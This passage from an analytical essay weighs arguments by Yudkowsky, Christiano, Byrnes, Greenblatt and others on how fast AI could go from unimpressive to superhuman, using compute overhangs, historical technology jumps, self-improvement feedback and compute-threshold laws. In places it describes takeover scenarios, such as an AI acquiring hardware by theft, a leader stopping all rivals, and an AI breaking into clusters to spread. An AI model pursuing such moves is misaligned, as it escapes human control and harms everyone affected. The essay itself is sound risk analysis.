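4. Little work separates a weak version of it from a superhuman one.

If all four premises are true, AI could go from unimpressive to superhuman before anyone could build new chip factories or collect new data. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four being true would be 24%. They are probably not independent, because a very simple algorithm would make the other premises more likely, so the combined chance should be somewhat higher.

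Yudkowsky has defended a version of this argument since his 2008 debate with Hanson, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the fullest statement of it. In his "extremely local" scenario, one project makes a basic algorithmic improvement and keeps it secret. Its AI can then improve itself and use far more hardware, which it may buy or steal. A competitor seven days behind has no chance, because the leader gains enough power in that time to stop everyone else. Yudkowsky also describes the danger of an overhang, in which an AI design might already be capable of improving itself in principle, and take off when an incautious group, excited by early results, runs it with 100,000 times as much computing power.

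Yudkowsky's 2007 paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* described intelligence as a system of many interdependent parts and rejected the search for one simple principle as "physics envy". In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, he still listed several parts, including a library of concepts and a memory for events. He supposed that chimpanzees have all of these and that adding some reflection produced humans. In his version, the jump comes from completing a set of parts, which may take more than a few pages to describe.

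Byrnes relies more on a simple core, and he gives numbers in *Foom & Doom 1*. He guesses that something like one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he expects that making it superhuman will take 0 to 30 person-years of research over 0 to 2 calendar years. At the low end, a single training run would take the AI from unimpressive to superhuman, perhaps within a week. For comparison, he cites *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, in which closing the same gap takes millions of person-years.

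### A short algorithm can be hard to find

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took 167 years to find, and the small code changes in Parameter Golf took thousands of attempts. Byrnes does not claim that the new algorithm will be easy to find either, and in 2025 he estimated that it was "probably 5 to 25 years" away. His figure of 30 person-years covers only the work done after the algorithm can do something notable that language models can't.

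He expects most of the work to come before that point because the new learner would have to reach human level from scratch, without first imitating people, as AlphaZero did in chess. Whatever gets it that far should also take it beyond what people know, with little more than extra training.

The premises about insights and compute are in tension. If the algorithm were easy to find, someone would probably have found it when compute was scarce, and it would have improved gradually as computers became faster. A large overhang therefore requires an algorithm that people fail to find for a long time, and the argument also requires that it be easy to improve once found. Such an algorithm is possible, but this is a stronger assumption than simplicity alone.

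In 2008 Hanson used Douglas Engelbart as an example of someone whose key insights were not enough on their own (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group could pull ahead of the world by using its tools to build better ones, this group looked well placed to do so. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few key ones.

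Yudkowsky answered that it matters a great deal how quickly a project's output feeds into its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. The distinction is reasonable, because Engelbart's tools helped his staff but did not change their brains. But it concerns what happens once AI can do research, and does not show that a few insights will be enough to build an AI that can.

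Hanson also listed conditions that let one competitor get far ahead, including "lumpy" design, where quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks make a large lead less likely, because rivals can copy the leader. A short algorithm would be lumpy, but it would also leak easily, since one employee could explain it to a rival in an afternoon. A short algorithm is therefore a better argument for a sudden rise in AI capability than for a single winner. Byrnes thinks a leak would make the rise even faster, because many groups would then work on the algorithm at once.

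### Whether worse versions come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expects someone to build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one, and argues that the worse AI would already transform the world. His "slow" takeoff would still be very fast by ordinary standards. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

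Christiano's reasoning is partly economic. If a company can raise a sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have profited by spending half as much on an AI that could transform the world without taking it over. People search hard for ideas that valuable. Christiano also sees few cases where a single missing idea, a "secret sauce", made the difference in a technology, and he thinks past AI applications depended relatively little on key insights.

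Yudkowsky agrees that there will be precursors but doesn't think they must have nearly the same effect. An AI with 19 of 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability. The Wright brothers' earlier machines did not fly almost as fast as their first airplane. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also thinks regulation could keep useful AI from having much effect on the economy, so output might grow at its usual rate until superhuman AI arrived.

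Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about chimpanzees for a similar reason. Humans have achieved vastly more than chimpanzees with a fairly similar brain, and Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a small change in design can make a mind far more capable. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness in science or industry, whereas AI developers do try to make their systems useful and so should find the intermediate versions that evolution skipped. Yudkowsky answers that developers' efforts do not guarantee that useful intermediate versions exist. His answer seems right, but the chimpanzee case is also weak evidence for a jump, because part of the human advantage came from language and accumulated knowledge.

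Byrnes asks supporters of a gradual rise to name a bottleneck that would let the new AI do impressive things but keep it from becoming superhuman, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Any particular obstacle might turn out to be easy to remove, and he can't see what else would then slow progress. Researchers who understood the brain's method in outline but got stuck on details could also draw on about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

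In a long reply to the essay, Greenblatt argues that the first version of the new algorithm might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and that matching the brain's efficiency could take a while. Developers with large clusters could use the inefficient version in the meantime. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence. Developers could also combine the new method with language models, which would spread its effects over a longer period.

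Byrnes doubts that the combination would help. He thinks that having to repeat whatever she heard in a given situation, even without understanding it, would interfere with a person's learning. If the hybrid were no better than a language model, it would not be impressive by his standard, so the period he is timing would not have begun.

This last reply shows how much his figures depend on when he starts counting. As language models improve, a new kind of AI has to do more before anyone calls it impressive. Language models now help to prove theorems that people failed to prove for more than a century, so a new learner might already be close to superhuman when it first outdid them. The time from "impressive" to "superhuman" would then be short even if the algorithm had improved steadily for years. But the new learner would also be a smaller improvement on the AI that already existed.

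Another commenter on the essay argues that the brain's algorithm must consist of parts that were each useful when they were added, because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps, or at least does little harm. If there were 20 such innovations, researchers could find some of them and have a weak AI, then spend a long time on the rest. Someone else objects that this depends on the order in which researchers find the parts. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that worked, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Researchers copying the brain might have the same problem. That would make the copying harder, because they would have to get many parts right before they saw any sign of success.

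Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the classic arguments for AI risk around 2020, criticised the "brain in a box" picture, in which a single system goes abruptly from little ability to general human ability. He found few detailed arguments that AI would arrive in this form. If AI instead takes over one task after another, many systems will be speeding up research before any one of them can do all of it. AI has so far developed more in this way. Language models write code and proofs but still fall short of people at other work. Byrnes can accept this, because he expects the jump to come from a different kind of AI.

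Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips will take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. This estimate excludes cases where other groups are deliberately holding back. He thinks a less extreme surprise is considerably more likely. He gives about a 10% chance that a sudden advance worth at least two years of overall AI progress will happen before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance that one will happen before AI is vastly superhuman.

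He also counts the huge investment in AI as mild evidence for a gradual rise, roughly doubling the odds in its favour. Supporters of a gradual rise expected AI to attract a lot of money before it became superhuman, while the sudden scenario is consistent with high or low investment. If Byrnes is right that language models are the wrong kind of AI, though, the money would mostly have paid for the overhang, and would be weak evidence about how the right kind will arrive.

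### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in the history of technology and measured each jump in years of earlier progress. It chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so its counts are more like an upper limit than an average:

| Trends that contain | Number out of 38 |
|---|---|
| a jump of more than 10 years | 20 |
| a jump of more than 100 years | 15 |
| a jump of more than 100 years that clearly departed from the earlier trend | 12 |

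Even among these trends, only 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps. Neither of the two AI trends, the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image recognition contest, had a jump of more than ten years of progress. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular, won the image recognition contest in 2012, but the evidence from it is thin because there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

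Most of the ten events behind the large, clear jumps don't look much like the discovery of a simple idea. They include huge projects that someone decided to pay for, such as an Egyptian pyramid, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, and two telegraph cables across the Atlantic. Three other cases are more informative about AI.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but could not affect the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly far enough. Anyone who had followed the speed and range of aeroplanes would have been much less surprised than someone who looked only at ships. A new learner could likewise improve unnoticed while it was still worse than language models at everything people paid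 for.

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a scientific discovery that caused a jump. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight had risen from half that of TNT to twice as much as TNT. An early atomic bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by this measure, equivalent to some 7,000 years of progress. But it was not clearly a more cost-effective explosive, because the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. AI Impacts' review of the arguments about AGI suggests that, in general, if people can see that an advance would be very valuable, they will spend more and more on it until the cost offsets much of the gain. This would not apply if nobody recognised the algorithm's value, as Byrnes expects.

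High-temperature superconductors are the closest parallel to a compute overhang. These materials carry electricity without resistance at temperatures well above the earlier records, and laboratories could make them with existing equipment once they knew the recipe. In 1986 a new compound raised the record temperature by 26 years' worth of earlier progress, and in 1987 a related compound raised it by another 140 years' worth. A worse version came first, as Christiano would expect, but only a year before the large jump. The record then rose about 14 times as fast as before.

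AI Impacts doubts that extra hardware can start a jump on its own. If more hardware brings large gains, developers will normally have bought it already. Copying a good program onto millions of computers usually makes little difference either, because each copy replaces a program that was only slightly worse. But surplus compute can greatly amplify a jump with another cause, such as the discovery of a much better algorithm. The size of the surplus therefore matters only if the algorithm arrives suddenly.

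Even if jumps are rare, one could still happen eventually. Yudkowsky notes that AI researchers keep trying new combinations of better algorithms and more compute, and that none has yet led to runaway self-improvement. He suggests using a rule due to Laplace: after n attempts without the event, the chance that it will happen on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2). After 100 such attempts, the chance is about 1% for the next one, but almost 50% for at least one success in the next 100. The rule ignores everything we know about AI, so these numbers only illustrate how a small chance per attempt can add up.

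### How large the overhang could be

The overhang depends on how much compute the new algorithm needs and how much is available. A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* uses 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations as a rough figure for a human lifetime. A brain performing the equivalent of 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second would reach this total in about 32 years. Training the example language model with 70 billion weights took slightly more compute than that. In 2025, this much compute cost about $200,000, and the commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years.

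Suppose the largest training runs use 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A new learner as efficient as a brain would need a thousandth of that. If the first version were 10,000 times less efficient than a brain, it would need 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, ten times as many as the largest runs use. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the largest developers would have enough after about a year and a half.

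The figure of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> is probably out of date. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Four years of growth at 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, would bring the largest runs to about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> in 2026. That may be too high, since outside estimates for the largest runs of 2025 were around 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, below the same trend. Companies rarely publish the true numbers, so it is safer to consider both ends of the range:

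| Efficiency of the first version | Operations needed | If the largest runs use 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | If they use 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 15,000 times enough | 300,000 times enough |
| Same as a brain | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1,000 times enough | 20,000 times enough |
| 1,000 times worse | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | just enough | 20 times enough |
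| 10,000 times worse | 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.6 years short | twice enough |
| 1,000,000 times worse | 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 4.9 years short | 2.8 years short |

The waiting times assume 4.1-fold growth. With the newer figure, a version 10,000 times less efficient than a brain would have a small surplus of compute instead of a shortage. But nobody knows how efficient a first version would be, and that matters more than the exact size of today's training runs.

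Byrnes's row comes from his guess that the new AI will need 1,000 times less training compute than language models used in 2022. He expects researchers to use at least ten H100 chips in practice and to finish in a couple of weeks. Each chip can perform up to about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so ten would perform about 10<sup>22</sup> in two weeks, which is within a factor of two of his guess. Memory is a more serious problem, because storing one two-byte number for each of the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> connections would take 200 terabytes, and a gaming card has only tens of gigabytes. His guess can be right only if a good algorithm needs thousands of times fewer stored numbers than the brain has connections.

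The requirement could also be much higher than a lifetime's worth of computation, because evolution shaped the brain over a vast number of earlier lives. Another person in the same discussion thinks evolution's total computation should get more weight in the estimate. Greenblatt gives it less weight because evolution was so inefficient, but agrees that it deserves some. Yudkowsky objected in 2013 to any attempt to predict AI's arrival from growth in computing power, because a better algorithm changes how much each computer can do. The table is consistent with his objection, because its figures depend heavily on the algorithm's efficiency.

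The effect of surplus compute depends on how much the learner improves with it. Greenblatt measures this improvement in standard deviations of human ability, where the best person in a field may be about 4.5 above the median. He estimates that AlphaZero's method gained roughly 2 to 4 standard deviations in Go for every tenfold increase in compute. For AI that already matches the best people, he expects a gain of about 1.2 per tenfold increase. He calls an AI strongly superhuman if it is 3 standard deviations better than the best person. At that rate, going from matching the best person to strongly superhuman takes about 300 times as much compute.

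With a thousandfold surplus, a developer could therefore go from matching the best people to strongly superhuman AI in its next large training run. Without a surplus, it would wait about four years for compute to grow that much, or about a year and a half if the algorithm also became ten times as efficient every year, which is Epoch AI's central estimate for language models. Both calculations assume that the new learner benefits from compute as much as Greenblatt expects, which nobody has tested.

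The overhang also makes it easier to look for the algorithm. A company that can afford a training run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations could instead run a thousand experiments, each with a human lifetime's worth of compute. This makes an early discovery more likely. The first version found is also more likely to be crude, because researchers have enough compute to test ideas that are still very inefficient.

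### When AI improves AI

A superhuman AI could improve its own algorithm, and this could speed up its rise. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear reactor, where the important number is k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For AI, suppose that each improvement lets the AI find k further improvements of the same size. If k is less than one, a first improvement leads in the end to a total of

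$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}.$$

The total is 2 when k = 0.5, 10 when k = 0.9, and 100 when k = 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the total has no limit. A small change in the AI's ability can therefore greatly change the outcome.

Christiano claims that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees about the order but says that a reactor with k = 0.999 behaves very differently from one with k = 1.001. Mediocre self-improvement might last only a month, or even an hour.

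The speed of the process also depends on how long each cycle takes. In the first reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons came out late, which slowed the reaction. With the same k and no late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

At k = 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 cycles. An AI that needed a two-week training run for each cycle would take 44 years to double its rate of improvement. With k = 2, it would take two weeks. A fast takeoff therefore requires the AI to pass the threshold by a wide margin or to improve itself without long training runs and experiments.

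An overhang helps because the AI can use its improvements on existing chips. Self-improvement can also make up for missing compute. Suppose the first version needs ten times as much compute as anyone has. Growth in compute alone would take about 20 months to close the gap. If people also make the algorithm ten times as efficient each year, the wait falls to about seven months. If AI then triples the rate at which the algorithm improves, the wait falls to just over three months. In this example, the shortage of compute delays the jump without making it gradual.

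The assumption that AI triples the rate of progress may be wrong. AI Impacts notes that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate everything else. Its example of past AI progress also shows that a single training run can be much faster than progress across a field. AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to above the best in roughly a day, according to Greenblatt's reading of its training curve. Go programs had taken many years to pass through the human range, as researchers improved one program after another.

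Byrnes gives self-improvement less weight than Yudkowsky does. He expects the new AI to be excellent at everything else by the time it is excellent at AI research, so the most important part of its rise would already be over. Self-improvement would only shorten the end of a period that he already expects to last two years at most.

Existing language models already do part of the work in AI research, so a feedback loop of self-improvement could begin before anyone finds a different algorithm. Progress would then already be faster when the new algorithm arrived, so the same advance would be a smaller discontinuity, measured in years of progress at that faster rate. Automated researchers might also find the algorithm sooner and improve it within weeks, which would make the takeoff faster.

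### Rules that depend on compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which AI models need special oversight, because regulators can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Training a learner as efficient as a brain would take about 1/30 of the European threshold, and training Byrnes's would take 1/500 of it.

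If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups could train a superhuman AI once the method became known. Governments could monitor every large data centre and still miss most of these groups, so he considers such monitoring only slightly helpful. The research leading to the algorithm is also hard to regulate, since it consists mostly of publishing papers and experimenting with small models. He thinks a ban on secret algorithms could make things worse, because it would make the method public sooner. A deliberate slowdown, which he expects would gain months at best, would require one group to be far ahead, keep its method secret and use its lead for safety tests.

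Greenblatt's account is more favourable to these rules. If the first powerful version needs a huge cluster, the developer will be one of a few large companies and its training run will be far above the thresholds, so the rules would work for a while. Suppose the first version takes 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations and the requirement falls tenfold each year. The requirement would drop below California's threshold after about a year and a half, below the European one after two and a half, and to Byrnes's figure after about five. Regulators would know by then what to look for, but lowering the threshold to match would cover more and more ordinary models.

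A law can also depend on what a model can do. The European Commission, for example, can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds. This works only if someone notices the model and tests it properly. Byrnes points out that an AI that keeps learning might fail a test and work out the answer later, so a single test before release would not show what it could learn to do.

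Chips would still limit how many copies of such an AI could run, even if they no longer limited who could train one. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs by then. Most of the largest clusters will probably belong to companies and governments that regulators already know. Controls on those clusters could slow the spread of an AI trained elsewhere, unless the AI could break into them.
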